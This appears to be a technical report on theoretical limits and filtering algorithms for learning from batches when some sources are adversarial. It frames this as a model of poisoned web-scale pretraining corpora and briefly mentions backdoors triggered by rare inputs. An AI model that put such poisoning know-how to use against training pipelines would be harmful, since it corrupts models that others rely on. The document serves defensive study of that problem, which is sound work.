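# Learning from data sources when some are adversarial, as a model of poisoned web-scale training corpora

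## Poisoned samples, poisoned sources and the question about web corpora

Data poisoning means planting or altering training data to change what a machine-learning model learns. A small amount of well-chosen data can be enough. Large language models are vulnerable because most of their training text comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (Qiao and Valiant, 2017) began a line of theory on how much damage an attacker can do when data arrive in groups, one per source, and the attacker controls only some of the sources. The damage shrinks with the square root of the amount of data each source supplies, provided the learner keeps track of which source supplied what.

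### How developers make a pretraining corpus

A pretraining corpus is the text used in a language model's first and longest round of training. Most of it usually starts as a crawl, a mass download of web pages, usually from Common Crawl, a public archive. Developers extract the readable text from each page, filter out spam and junk, delete duplicates, and then decide how much of each kind of text to include.

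*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open language model, gives figures for each step. Its developers began with 104 Common Crawl snapshots holding 252.6 billion documents. Filters for blocklisted addresses, length, stray symbols, repetition and language cut these to 38.8 billion. Deleting exact copies left 12.8 billion, and deleting near-copies and repeated passages left 9.7 billion. The developers sorted these into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality, but not by the website each page came from. They then trained many small models on different blends to find a good blend, and ended with 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), 76 per cent of them from Common Crawl.

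Other pipelines are similar. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) started with 184.9 billion documents and had 41.4 billion left after deleting exact copies. Some developers reuse data that others have filtered. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a mix of about 450 billion tokens, roughly 80 per cent of it web text, which draws on two existing web corpora and adds only a few light filters. A poisoned page that gets past one group's filters can therefore end up in another group's training data.

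### Samples and distances

The theory replaces all this text with samples from a probability distribution, for instance over the words that might follow a given phrase. In this much simpler setting, a learner has to work out the distribution from the samples.

To say how wrong the learner is, one needs a distance between distributions. The usual choice is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Take a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. They differ by 0.1 on heads and by 0.1 on tails, so they are 0.1 apart. With more than two outcomes an event can be any set S of outcomes, and the distance also equals half the sum of the differences on single outcomes:

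Δ(p, q) = max over S of [p(S) − q(S)] = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no outcome in common. Some papers use the L1 distance, which is the same sum without the half, so their figures are twice as large.

Samples are independent when the result of one does not change the odds of any other. Two independent tosses of the 60 per cent coin both land heads with probability 0.36. If the second toss copied the first, that probability would be 0.6, and the learner would learn nothing more about the coin from it.

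With enough honest, independent samples, a learner can estimate the true distribution as accurately as needed. Jain and Orlitsky (2019), in *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches*, cite the known result that the expected L1 error is about √(2(k−1)/(πs)) for s samples and k possible outcomes. For 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, this gives a total variation error of about 0.004, and four times as many tosses would halve it.

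### An adversary who corrupts single samples

A sample-level adversary controls a fraction β of the samples, and no labels tell the learner which ones. *A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2020) uses two coins to show why infinite data does not help against this adversary. One coin always lands heads, so its distribution over heads and tails is (1, 0). The other lands tails with probability β, so its distribution is (1−β, β).

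If the true coin is (1, 0), the adversary makes all its tosses tails, and the learner sees a fraction β of tails. If the true coin is (1−β, β), the adversary tosses that coin honestly, and the learner sees the same fraction. More tosses let the learner estimate this fraction more precisely, but don't help it tell which coin produced them. The distances from the learner's answer to the two coins add up to at least β, so at least one of them is β/2 or more. At β = 10 per cent, the safest answer is "95 per cent heads", which is off by 0.05 whichever coin is the true one.

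An error floor is an error that no learner can avoid in the worst case, however much data it has. This floor is not specific to coins. Kamath, Majid and colleagues explain in *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy* (2026) that an adversary can turn one distribution into another at distance γ by moving a fraction γ of the probability, so a learner who ignores where samples came from cannot avoid an error of the same order as the corrupted fraction.

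The floor also does not depend on a very well-informed adversary. *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (2025) distinguishes an oblivious adversary, who can change the distribution behind the samples but not the individual draws, from an adaptive one, who looks at the draws and then edits them. An oblivious adversary can already carry out the two-coin trick.

Classification has floors of the same kind. Each sample is an input with a label, such as an email marked as spam or not, and the learner has to produce a rule for labelling new inputs. Random mistakes in the labels are fairly harmless, unlike deliberate ones. According to *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025), many efficient algorithms can reach any accuracy even when each label flips at random with some fixed probability below one half.

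In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li let an adversary choose both the input and the label of each example with probability β. They proved that no learner can then guarantee an error below β/(1−β). Their proof uses two possible rules that the adversary can make indistinguishable. In a simplified version, two rules for classifying email disagree on only one message, which makes up a fraction ε of the honest traffic. Correctly labelled copies of that message arrive at a rate of (1−β)ε, and the adversary sends copies with the wrong label at a rate of β. When β = (1−β)ε, both labels appear equally often whichever rule is true, so the learner can only guess. A wrong guess gives an error of ε, which equals β/(1−β), or about 11 per cent when β is 10 per cent.

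*PAC Learning with Nasty Noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 1999) gives the adversary more power by letting it see the whole training set before choosing which examples to delete and replace. This raises the error floor to 2β, because replacing a correct example with a false one removes a vote for the right label and adds one for the wrong label. The disputed message can now make up 2β of the traffic, because the adversary has to relabel only half of the copies to produce a tie.

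Both figures apply to learners that must commit to one label per input. Blanc (2026) proved in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* that a learner allowed to randomize its answers does better. Against Kearns and Li's adversary, the best possible error is half of β/(1−β). Against the adversary of Bshouty and colleagues, it is 3β/2, or β if the learner also knows how often each input occurs. On the disputed message, for example, tossing a coin is wrong half the time, while a fixed label might be wrong every time. These minimum errors still grow in proportion to β, and more data does not lower them.

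### Phones, typos and batches

All of these limits concern individual samples, but samples often come grouped by source. Qiao and Valiant imagined a company that wants to learn which word people mean when they type a given misspelling, using data from millions of phone users. One person types far too little to settle the question, so the company has to combine data from many people. These people differ, since some have wider fingers than others, and a few may want to embarrass the company, as sabotage or as a stunt. Qiao and Valiant had in mind the "Google bombing" of 2006, when coordinated links made George W. Bush's biography the top result for "miserable failure".

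The company knows which phone each correction came from. Each phone user is a source, and everything that one source supplies is a batch. (This is unrelated to the other machine learning sense of "batch", the examples used in one training step.) A batch-level adversary who controls one phone in a hundred can write anything on those phones but can't change anything on the others. A sample-level adversary with the same share of the data could instead change one correction in a hundred on every phone, and no phone would look odd.

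Jain and Orlitsky show how grouping samples into batches helps, using an example with three batches, one of them written by an adversary. The learner estimates the distribution from each batch separately, finds the two estimates that are closest together, and averages them. If the adversary's batch is in that pair, its estimate is at least as close to the honest one as the two honest estimates are to each other, so it cannot move the average far. The error is comparable to that of a single honest batch and goes to zero as the batches grow, even though a third of the data is false. If the learner pooled the same samples instead, the error would have a floor of at least 1/6.

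### The model and what it assumes

The general model has m batches of n samples each. The adversary writes at most βm of the batches, and the rest are honest. The samples in an honest batch come from a distribution within total variation distance η of the target distribution p, which the learner wants to estimate. The honest deviation η allows for differences between honest users, such as wider fingers, though many papers set it to zero to simplify the proofs. If a million phones each send a hundred corrections and the adversary controls one phone in a hundred, then m is 1,000,000, n is 100 and β is 0.01.

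The learner receives all m batches, kept separate but not labeled as honest or adversarial, and must return an estimate of p. *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) instead requires a classifier and measures its excess risk, which is how much more often it errs than the best classifier in its class. In both versions β must be below one half, because an adversary controlling half the batches could give a rival distribution as much support as the true one.

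In this literature, n can mean the batch size, the number of batches or the number of possible outcomes, and η is the honest deviation in some papers and the adversarial fraction in others. From here on, this report uses Jain and Orlitsky's notation, shown in the top row.

| | Adversarial fraction | Batch size | Number of batches | Honest deviation | Possible outcomes | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
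| Jain and Orlitsky | β | n | m | η | k | δ |
| Qiao and Valiant | ε | k | m | η | n | δ |
| Konstantinov and colleagues | α | m | N | none | none | δ |
| Kamath and colleagues | η | m | n | ω | k | β |

The chance of failure is the small probability that an unlucky draw of honest data makes the learner fail. Konstantinov and colleagues assume that all honest sources share one distribution, so their setting has no honest deviation.

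The model makes strict assumptions about honest batches. Samples within an honest batch are independent, so a user's hundredth correction does not depend on the earlier ones. Honest batches are also independent of one another, meaning that no honest user copies from another, and Jain and Orlitsky state this condition explicitly. Finally, honest batches reach the learner exactly as their sources produced them, because the adversary cannot insert even one sample into them.

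The adversary is almost unconstrained. Its batches need not come from any distribution, they can be coordinated with each other, and Qiao and Valiant let the adversary write them after seeing the honest ones. Konstantinov and colleagues give guarantees against two kinds of adversary. A "fixed-set" adversary controls certain sources from the start, like a hacker who has broken into a few participants' machines, while a "flexible-set" adversary inspects everybody's data before choosing which sources to take over. The flexible-set adversary is stronger because it can bias the data through its choice of which honest sources to remove, even before it writes any data of its own.

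A pretraining corpus resembles a collection of batches, a few of them hostile, if each website is treated as a phone and its pages as the corrections. But it isn't clear that a model with independent samples, independent sources and untouched honest batches describes a corpus gathered from many websites. Two thirds of the documents that passed the filters of *Olmo 3* were exact copies of others, and Li and colleagues found clusters of up to hundreds of thousands of pages built on one template, such as salary calculators that differ only in the state they cover. Independent draws from a distribution would not repeat like this. An attacker also may not need its own website if it can get text onto someone else's.

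## Why the adversary's power shrinks with the square root of the batch size

If the model's assumptions hold, an adversary who controls a fraction β of the batches can always force an error of about β/√n, where n is the batch size, but a careful learner can keep the error from growing much larger. The square root comes from the chance variation between honest batches, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The learner can detect false batches that deviate by more than this variation.

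### How far a false batch can stray unnoticed

Suppose each honest phone sends the results of n tosses of the same coin, which lands heads with probability p. The share of heads varies by chance from phone to phone, with variance p(1−p)/n. Its standard deviation, a measure of how far it typically falls from p, is therefore at most 1/(2√n). For a fair coin and 100 tosses, the standard deviation is 0.05, so roughly 19 in 20 honest phones report between 40 and 60 heads.

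Suppose the adversary controls one phone in a hundred. If all its phones report 100 heads, they raise the overall share of heads by 0.005. But an honest phone would practically never report 100 heads, so the learner can throw these batches out. If the adversary's phones report 55 heads, they look ordinary, but they raise the overall share by only 0.0005. With 10,000 tosses per phone, the standard deviation falls to 0.005, and false batches one standard deviation above the mean raise the overall share by 0.00005.

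Jain and Orlitsky base their algorithm on the observation that false batches within a few standard deviations of the truth can shift the overall average by only about β/√n. To shift it more, many of them must lie further from the truth, which makes them stand out.

That doesn't yet prove a floor, because a cleverer learner might look for subtler signs, such as slightly too many phones with 55 heads. Qiao and Valiant ruled this out by constructing two situations with different right answers but exactly the same data.

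### Two coins and n tosses

If the learner had infinitely many batches, it would know exactly how often each possible batch (a sequence of n results) occurs, and it could learn nothing more from the data.

Two coins p′ and q′ land heads with probabilities (1−γ)/2 and (1+γ)/2, so the total variation distance between them is γ. A batch of n independent tosses has distribution P if the coin is p′ and Q if it is q′. P and Q are called n-fold products because the probability of a sequence of independent tosses is the product of the probabilities of the individual tosses.

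P and Q are further apart than the two coins, because n tosses give more information than one, but they are not n times as far apart. The expected number of heads in a batch differs by γn between the coins, while the standard deviation of that number is about √n/2. The difference is therefore about 2γ√n standard deviations, so four times as many tosses make the coins only twice as easy to tell apart.

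The exact argument uses another measure of difference, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, taken over draws from the first distribution. For one toss of these coins it equals γ ln((1+γ)/(1−γ)), which is at most 4γ² when γ is below one half. Since the tosses are independent, their probabilities multiply and the logarithms add, so a batch of n tosses has a divergence of at most 4nγ². A standard result called Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation distance by the square root of half the divergence:

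Δ(P, Q) ≤ √(4nγ²/2) = γ√(2n)

Tensorization uses the distance between single samples to bound the distance between whole batches. If γ = β/√(2n), the two batch distributions are at most β apart.

### Batches that hide the difference

From here on, the proof treats a whole batch as if it were one sample. An adversary who controls a fraction β of ordinary samples can make two distributions indistinguishable whenever they are within β/(1−β) of each other. Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model*, use this principle to derive limits for many estimation problems. Since P and Q are at most β apart, it applies to them too. Qiao and Valiant's Lemma 2.1 spells out which batches the adversary has to write:

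1. For every possible batch x, take the larger of P(x) and Q(x), and call it A(x).
2. Add up A(x) over all batches. The sum, α, is 1 + Δ(P, Q), because P alone sums to 1 and the maximum adds only the amounts by which Q exceeds P. So α is at most 1 + β, which is less than 1/(1−β).
3. Divide A by α, so that it sums to 1. The result, A/α, is the distribution of batches that the learner will see in both situations.
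4. If the true coin is p′, honest sources supply (1−β)P(x) of each batch x. The adversary supplies the rest, by drawing its batches from the distribution [A(x)/α − (1−β)P(x)]/β. If the true coin is q′, it does the same with Q in place of P.

The adversary's probabilities must sum to 1 and never be negative. They sum to (1 − (1−β))/β = 1. None is negative, because 1/α is at least 1−β and A(x) is at least P(x), so the honest sources' contribution to the probability of any batch x, (1−β)P(x), is at most A(x)/α.

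The smallest interesting case has two tosses per batch. With β = 0.1 and n = 2, the gap γ is 0.05, so the coins land heads with probabilities 0.475 and 0.525. Out of 100,000 batches, these are the expected numbers of each kind:

| Batch | Honest, if the coin is 0.475 | Adversarial | Honest, if the coin is 0.525 | Adversarial | Total in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads | 20,306 | 5,944 | 24,806 | 1,444 | 26,250 |
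| One head | 44,888 | 2,612 | 44,888 | 2,612 | 47,500 |
| No heads | 24,806 | 1,444 | 20,306 | 5,944 | 26,250 |

The learner sees only the last column. The adversary sends extra pairs of heads when the coin leans towards tails, and extra pairs of tails when the coin leans towards heads. The adversary also has to send some batches that work against its aim, because otherwise the totals would not match.

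This adversary is not especially powerful. It has to know the true coin and its share of the batches, but it can write its batches without seeing any honest ones.

Because the data are the same in both situations, the learner must be wrong by at least γ/2 in one of them, just as with the two coins of the sample-level adversary. Randomizing doesn't help, because the learner's chances of coming closer than γ/2 in the two situations add up to at most 1. This is why Qiao and Valiant's theorem states that no algorithm can get its error below this floor with probability greater than one half. With γ = β/√(2n), the floor is β/(2√(2n)).

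### Why differences between honest sources count in full

So far the honest sources have all drawn from the target distribution. The model also lets them differ from it by up to the honest deviation η, and the proof needs only a small change to include this. Leave all the batches as they are, with honest sources tossing p′ or q′, but move the two targets apart. The first target now lands heads with a probability η lower than p′, and the second with a probability η higher than q′. Both moves are within the rules. The targets are now γ + 2η apart, the data are still identical, and half the distance is

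η + β/(2√(2n))

This is the full result, in total variation distance. It holds for β below one half and η below one quarter.

Neither β nor n reduces η, because the honest sources may all deviate from the target in the same direction. If every phone user has wide fingers, all the phones show the same skew in their typos, and none of them stands out. With larger batches, the learner estimates the skewed distribution more precisely but gets no closer to the target. The floor would be η even with no adversary. Honest deviations in different directions could partly cancel, but the model doesn't guarantee this.

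Papers state this result in three forms that look inconsistent because they measure η and the error sometimes in total variation distance and sometimes in L1 distance, which is twice as large.

| Where stated | Unit of η | Unit of the error | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and Orlitsky, 2020 | total variation | total variation | η + β/(2√(2n)) |
| Qiao and Valiant | total variation | L1 | 2η + β/√(2n) |
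| Jain and Orlitsky, 2019 | L1 | L1 | η + β/√(2n) |

Doubling the first row gives the second. Replacing 2η in the second row with η, measured in L1 distance, gives the third. Qiao and Valiant's theorem is worded with η in L1 distance, but their proof uses total variation, and the 2η is correct only for total variation.

### The floor in numbers

If β = 0.1, n = 50 and there is no honest deviation, then √(2n) is 10 and γ is 0.01. No learner can then tell a coin that lands heads with probability 0.495 from one with probability 0.505. The best answer is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.005 in either case. A sample-level adversary with the same share of the data could force an error of 0.05, which is ten times as large.

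The adversary's batches in this example look unremarkable. If the true coin has a 0.495 probability of heads, honest batches average 24.75 heads, and the adversary has to bring the overall average up to 25. Since it writes a tenth of the batches, its own must average 27.25 heads, which is 2.5 more than the honest average, or about 0.7 of a standard deviation. It sends batches with 30 heads about two and a half times as often as an honest source does, and batches with 25 heads or fewer about half as often.

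With β = 0.01 and n = 10,000, the floor is about 0.000035, compared with 0.005 for a sample-level adversary. A sample-level adversary controlling only 0.007 per cent of the samples would do the same damage. In the earlier example of a million phones, where β is also 0.01 but n is 100, the floor is about 0.00035.

*Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (Chen, Li and Moitra, 2019) points out that a batch size of 1 gives the ordinary sample-level problem. In that case the formula gives 0.35β, slightly below the known lower bound of β/2, so its constant is not the best possible.

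Part of the slack comes from Pinsker's inequality. *On the tensorization of the variational distance* (Kontorovich, 2024) proves that for mirror-image coins like these, the batch distributions are at most γ√n apart, without the factor √2. Using this bound in Qiao and Valiant's construction raises the floor to β/(2√n), which is about 0.007 for β = 0.1 and n = 50 and still shrinks with the square root of n.

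### Why the floor is not much higher

The argument also works in the other direction. Suppose that η is zero and that the learner has unlimited data and computing time. The adversary replaces only a fraction β of the batches, so the distribution of batches that the learner observes is within β of the honest one. The learner can search all candidate targets for one whose n-fold product is within β of the observed distribution. The true target passes this test, so the search always succeeds, and the candidate it returns has a batch distribution within 2β of the true one.

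The last step is to show that two distributions with similar batches must themselves be similar. Qiao and Valiant proved that when two distributions are a small distance γ apart, their n-fold products are at least γ√n/15 apart. Kontorovich later proved a stronger bound of about 0.18γ√n, which holds when γ√n is at most 1. By this bound, the candidate is within about 11β/√n of the true distribution, provided β is below about 9 per cent.

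The constants in the two limits differ widely, at about 11 and about one half, but both limits are proportional to β/√n. They hold for any number of possible outcomes, so the upper limit on the error from the adversary is the same even when the learner estimates a distribution over a whole vocabulary. The search would take far too long in practice, but faster algorithms achieve an error within a factor of about √log(1/β) of the lower limit.

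### More batches or larger batches

Adding batches does not lower the floor, because the adversary's share stays the same. If the company recruits ten million phones instead of one million, the adversary has 100,000 instead of 10,000. It fills them with the same mix of batches, so the data still fit both coins equally well.

More batches do reduce the error from chance. For a fair coin, this error is about 0.4/√(nm), where m is the number of batches. It falls below the floor of β/(2√(2n)) once m exceeds about 1.3/β². This threshold doesn't depend on the batch size n, because both errors shrink with √n. For β = 0.01 it is about 13,000 batches, and beyond that, extra phones help less and less. More corrections from each phone still reduce both errors if they are independent of the earlier ones.

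The same pattern appears outside discrete distributions. Tian, Li and Avella Medina (2026), in *Contaminated Multi-task Learning with Heterogeneity*, consider sources that each supply n measurements, scattered in a bell curve around the source's own average in d dimensions. The learner tries to estimate the average for each honest source. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the smallest possible error is the sum of three terms:

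√(d/(nm)) + min{h, √(d/n)} + β/√n

Here h measures how much the honest sources differ. Only the first term falls as sources are added. The last term is the adversary's contribution, which is again β/√n and does not grow with the number of dimensions.

The middle term is at most √(d/n), roughly the error from using one source's data alone, because the learner can treat each source separately when they differ too much to be useful to each other. This doesn't work in Qiao and Valiant's setting, where the learner estimates a single target that may not exactly match any source.

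### Rare events

The proof uses nearly fair coins, for which chance variation is largest. The frequency of a very rare event varies much less between honest batches, so the adversary can change it less without being detected.

Suppose the company wants to know whether people never mean a certain word by a given misspelling, or mean it with probability δ. In the second case, an honest batch of n corrections contains the word at least once with probability 1 − (1−δ)ⁿ, which is close to nδ when nδ is small. To hide which case is true, the adversary leaves the word out of its own batches if people do use it, and otherwise imitates the honest batches that would have contained it. This works only if those batches make up no more than a fraction β of the total, so the company can tell the two cases apart once nδ exceeds about β.

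With δ = β/n, the adversary can still hide the difference, and the best guess, δ/2, is wrong by β/(2n) in both cases. The floor near zero is therefore of order β/n instead of β/√n. For β = 0.01 and n = 10,000, the adversary can hide a probability of up to about one in a million, and the floor is about 0.0000005, roughly 70 times lower than for nearly fair coins.

A comparison based on Kontorovich's paper shows that whether an adversary can hide a small difference between two coins depends on how biased the coins are. Keep n at 10,000 and take two pairs of coins, where the probabilities of heads within each pair differ by 1/n, or 0.0001. The first pair is nearly fair, with probabilities 0.49995 and 0.50005. The difference amounts to one extra head per batch on average, while chance alone moves the number of heads by about 50. The batch distributions are at most 0.01 apart, so an adversary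 with one batch in a hundred can hide the difference. The second pair has probabilities 0 and 0.0001. The first of these coins never produces a head, while about 63 per cent of honest batches from the second contain at least one, so an adversary with one per cent of the batches cannot hide the difference.

Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions*, give one formula for both situations. For coins with heads probabilities p and q, the distance between batches of n tosses is, up to a constant factor,

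min{1, n|p−q|, √n·|p−q| / √((p+q)(2−p−q))}

For nearly fair coins, the denominator is about 1 and the third term is the smallest as long as it doesn't exceed 1, so the distance grows with √n. When one probability is zero and the other is well below 1/n, the second term is the smallest, and the distance grows with n.

By the same formula, the adversary can force an error of about β√(p/n) for an uncommon event with probability p. The error falls as the event gets rarer, until p is about 1/n and an honest source produces the event about once per batch. For rarer events, it stays at about β/n.

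Even with a lower floor, the adversary can distort estimates of rare events, because a tiny error can be large compared with the event's true probability. With β = 0.01 and n = 10,000, the adversary can shift the estimate for a nearly fair coin by less than one part in ten thousand, but it can make an event with a true probability of one in a hundred million look a hundred times as likely. Such relative errors matter for backdoors, which are behaviours learned from poisoned data that appear only when a chosen trigger is in the input.

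## How a learner finds and removes the bad batches

Other algorithms avoid the slow search through all candidate distributions by taking one event at a time, such as "the user meant one of these three words", and comparing how often it occurs in each batch. Bad batches that do significant damage must have an unusual frequency for at least one event. But k possible outcomes give 2ᵏ events, and the learner doesn't know in advance which one the adversary has attacked.

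### Estimating every event

For each of the 2ᵏ events, Qiao and Valiant's main algorithm counts how many batches contain the event zero times, once, and so on up to n times. If every batch were honest and drew from the target distribution, these counts would follow a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a coin. The adversary can distort at most a fraction β of the batches, so the algorithm looks for a probability whose binomial distribution lies within 2β of the observed counts. When honest sources differ by up to η, it allows a mixture of binomials with nearby probabilities. The estimate for each event is off by at most 3η + 60β/√n.

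The separate estimates may be inconsistent. For example, the estimated probabilities of "the" and "not the" might add up to more than 1. The algorithm therefore uses a linear program, a standard way of finding numbers that satisfy many linear inequalities, to find a single distribution that matches every estimate to within the margin. A solution exists because the true distribution meets this condition. Any solution differs from the true distribution by at most twice the margin on every event, so the final error is at most 6η + 120β/√n.

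This has the same form as the lower limit, but the proof requires β below 1/900, and the running time grows with the number of events. There are about a million events for 20 possible words and about 10¹⁸ for 60. Qiao and Valiant's other method tabulates how often each complete batch occurs and fits an n-fold product to the table. The table has kⁿ cells, so this method works only for very small batches. It also requires η to be zero.

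### The corruption score

Jain and Orlitsky (2019) use filtering, which deletes suspicious batches and pools the rest. Even a learner that had the true distribution couldn't judge a batch by its overall distance from it, because a small honest batch can also be far away. Suppose 10,000 words are equally likely and an honest phone sends a batch of 100 corrections. The batch covers at most 1% of the words, so its total variation distance from the distribution that produced it is at least 0.99. But for any single event, the frequency in most honest batches is within a few multiples of 1/√n of the true probability, where n is the number of samples in a batch.

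The filter needs β, or an upper limit on it, as an input. In the version that Jain and Orlitsky gave in 2020, it works like this:

1. For an event S and a batch b, compute μ_b(S), the share of the batch's n samples that fall in S.
2. Take the median of these shares over all m batches, med(S). It stands in for the unknown true probability. Because fewer than half the batches are false, the adversary cannot move it far.
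3. Give each batch a corruption score for S. The score is zero if μ_b(S) is within 3√(ln(6e/β)/n) of the median, where e is about 2.718. Otherwise it is the squared difference, (μ_b(S) − med(S))².
4. Add up the scores of all remaining batches and compare the sum with κ = βm ln(6e/β)/n. If the sum is below 25κ, leave the batches alone and go to the next event.
5. If it is 25κ or more, delete batches one at a time, picking each at random with probability proportional to its score, until the sum falls below 20κ.
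6. After going through all the events, pool the samples in the remaining batches and use their frequencies as the estimate.

With enough batches, the honest batches' scores add up to at most κ on every event, with high probability. While the total score is at least 20κ, honest batches therefore account for at most a twentieth of it, and each deletion removes a false batch with probability at least 0.95. Only βm batches are false, so the filter can't run for long. With a million phones, 10,000 of them false, it would very probably delete no more than about 1,000 of the 990,000 honest ones.

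The random choice matters because an adversary could exploit a filter that always deleted the batch with the highest score. It could keep its own batches' scores just below those of the most extreme honest batches, so that the filter would delete the honest ones first.

The false batches that survive lie close to the median or are few in number, so they can't shift the pooled average by much.

### Ten phones

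Suppose ten phones each send 10,000 corrections of the typo "teh". Users mean "the", "tech" or "tea" with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Phone 10 is false, and the learner sets β to 0.1. These are the shares that each phone reports:

| Phone | the | tech | tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.503 | 0.299 | 0.198 |
| 2 | 0.496 | 0.303 | 0.201 |
| 3 | 0.508 | 0.294 | 0.198 |
| 4 | 0.499 | 0.297 | 0.204 |
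| 5 | 0.492 | 0.305 | 0.203 |
| 6 | 0.501 | 0.304 | 0.195 |
| 7 | 0.505 | 0.293 | 0.202 |
| 8 | 0.497 | 0.302 | 0.201 |
| 9 | 0.499 | 0.303 | 0.198 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.060 | 0.440 |
| Median | 0.4995 | 0.3005 | 0.201 |
| Average of all ten | 0.500 | 0.276 | 0.224 |

Three words give eight events, but the learner needs to check only three. The event with no words and the event with all three have the same frequency in every batch, and each remaining event deviates exactly as much as its complement, so checking "the" also covers "not the".

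With β = 0.1, ln(6e/β) is about 5.09. A batch gets a positive score only if it lies more than 0.068 from the median, which is 3√(5.09/10,000). κ is 0.1 × 10 × 5.09/10,000, or about 0.00051, so deletion starts at 25κ, or 0.0127, and ends at 20κ, or 0.0102.

On "the", every phone is within 0.0085 of the median, so all scores are zero, and phone 10 looks better than most. On "tech", phone 10 is 0.2405 below the median and scores 0.0578, while the others still score zero. The total is above 0.0127 and phone 10 accounts for all of it, so the filter is certain to delete phone 10. The remaining phones have no positive scores on "tea" either. Their averages are 0.500, 0.300 and 0.200, which happen to match the truth exactly. Pooling all ten phones would have given an error of 0.024.

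The filter's limits are very loose. If phone 10 had reported 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, its score on "tech" would have been 0.0101, and the filter would have kept the batch even though it lies more than 20 standard deviations from the truth. Keeping it would move the estimate by 0.01, nearly 30 times the floor for these values of β and n. The limits are this loose because their constants must be large enough for a proof that covers every event and every β up to 0.4. Ten batches are also far too few for the proof to apply. For their experiments, Jain and Orlitsky chose the filter's parameters with a small simulation.

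### Finding the worst event

Checking all 2ᵏ events is no faster than running Qiao and Valiant's algorithm. Jain and Orlitsky's 2019 paper gives a way to find a badly corrupted event without listing them all.

False batches that lie far from the rest increase the variance between batches. But the event with the largest variance isn't necessarily corrupted, because chance variation is largest for events with a probability near one half. So for each event S, the filter compares the observed variance of μ_b(S) between batches with the variance expected from chance alone. The expected variance is p̄(S)(1 − p̄(S))/n, which treats the pooled average p̄(S) as the true probability. If all batches are honest, the two variances nearly agree. False batches raise the observed variance in proportion to the square of their deviation but hardly change the expected variance, which depends only on the pooled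 average.

In the phone example, the observed variance for "the" is 0.000019 and the predicted variance is 0.000025, so nothing looks wrong. For "tech", the observed variance is 0.0052, far above the predicted 0.00002.

To find the event with the largest gap, the filter must choose which outcomes to include. If +1 stands for "in" and −1 for "out", the gap is a quadratic function of these choices, with coefficients from a k × k matrix that is easy to compute from the data. Maximizing such a function exactly is too slow in general. A method by Alon and Naor instead solves a semidefinite program, an easier problem in which vectors replace the +1s and −1s, and then rounds the vectors to an event whose gap is at least 56 per cent of the largest.

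The filter searches, deletes batches according to their scores on the event it found, and repeats until the gap is at most 75β ln(6e/β)/n. (Jain and Orlitsky print this limit as 75κ, but κ has to be divided by m because the variance is an average over batches.) In the phone example the limit is 0.0038, so the filter deletes phone 10, finds no gap above the limit among the other nine, and stops. The procedure runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows as a fixed power of the number of outcomes and batches rather than doubling with each extra outcome.

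### How accurate the filter is

With enough batches, the error of the filtered estimate is at most of order

β√(log(1/β)/n)

This is the floor multiplied by √log(1/β), a factor of about 2 when β is 0.01. The factor arises because the most extreme hundredth of honest batches lie a few standard deviations from the truth, and an adversary with one batch in a hundred can place all its batches at about that distance. Chen, Li and Moitra (2020), in *Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted Batches*, think it plausible that no polynomial-time algorithm can avoid the factor, because there is evidence of a similar gap between the floor and what such algorithms can achieve in the related problem of estimating the centre of a bell curve in many dimensions.

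The constant in the error bound is a more serious problem for anyone relying on the guarantee. For the fast filter, Jain and Orlitsky prove a total variation error of at most 50β√(ln(6e/β)/n). Pooling all the data without filtering gives an error of at most β, apart from sampling error. At β = 0.1, the filter's bound is smaller than β only if each batch has more than about 12,700 samples. The filter does much better than its bound in experiments, but the theorem alone gives no useful guarantee for phones that send a hundred corrections each.

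Differences between honest sources add a multiple of η to the error. Jain and Orlitsky point out that the filter needs nothing sophisticated to handle them, since even the error from pooling has the best possible dependence on η.

The number of batches needed depends on how rich the family of events is. The standard measure of richness is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, V, which is the size of the largest set of points that the family shatters. A family shatters a set if, for every subset, some event in the family contains every point in that subset and none of the others in the set. For intervals on a line, V is 2. They shatter any two points, because an interval can contain both, either one or neither, but they can't shatter three, because any interval that contains the outer two also contains the middle one. For unions of up to r intervals, V is 2r, and for all possible events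 on k outcomes, it is k.

Jain and Orlitsky proved that their general filter reaches the error above with about

V log(n/β)/β²

batches, plus a smaller term for the chance of failure. For 1,000 possible words and β = 0.1, V/β² is 100,000. In total samples, this is only a logarithmic factor more than a learner would need for the same accuracy if everyone were honest, so protection against the adversary costs little extra data. With fewer batches, the ordinary error from chance, about √(k/(nm)) for k outcomes, is larger than the adversary's contribution.

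### Where filtering is fast

The general filter works for any family of events with a finite V, including events about continuous quantities such as heights or prices. Such a family can contain infinitely many events, so the filter first replaces it with a finite list. Every event in the family must differ from some event on the list on at most a β/√n fraction of the pooled data. Jain and Orlitsky proved that such a list suffices even though false batches influence its choice.

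But the list can be enormous, and the filter has to go through all of it. The bound on its length grows like (8e√n/β)^V, which has more than 40 digits when V = 10, n = 100 and β = 0.01. The result, which Jain and Orlitsky call "non-constructive", therefore shows how much data is enough, but in general it doesn't give a usable algorithm.

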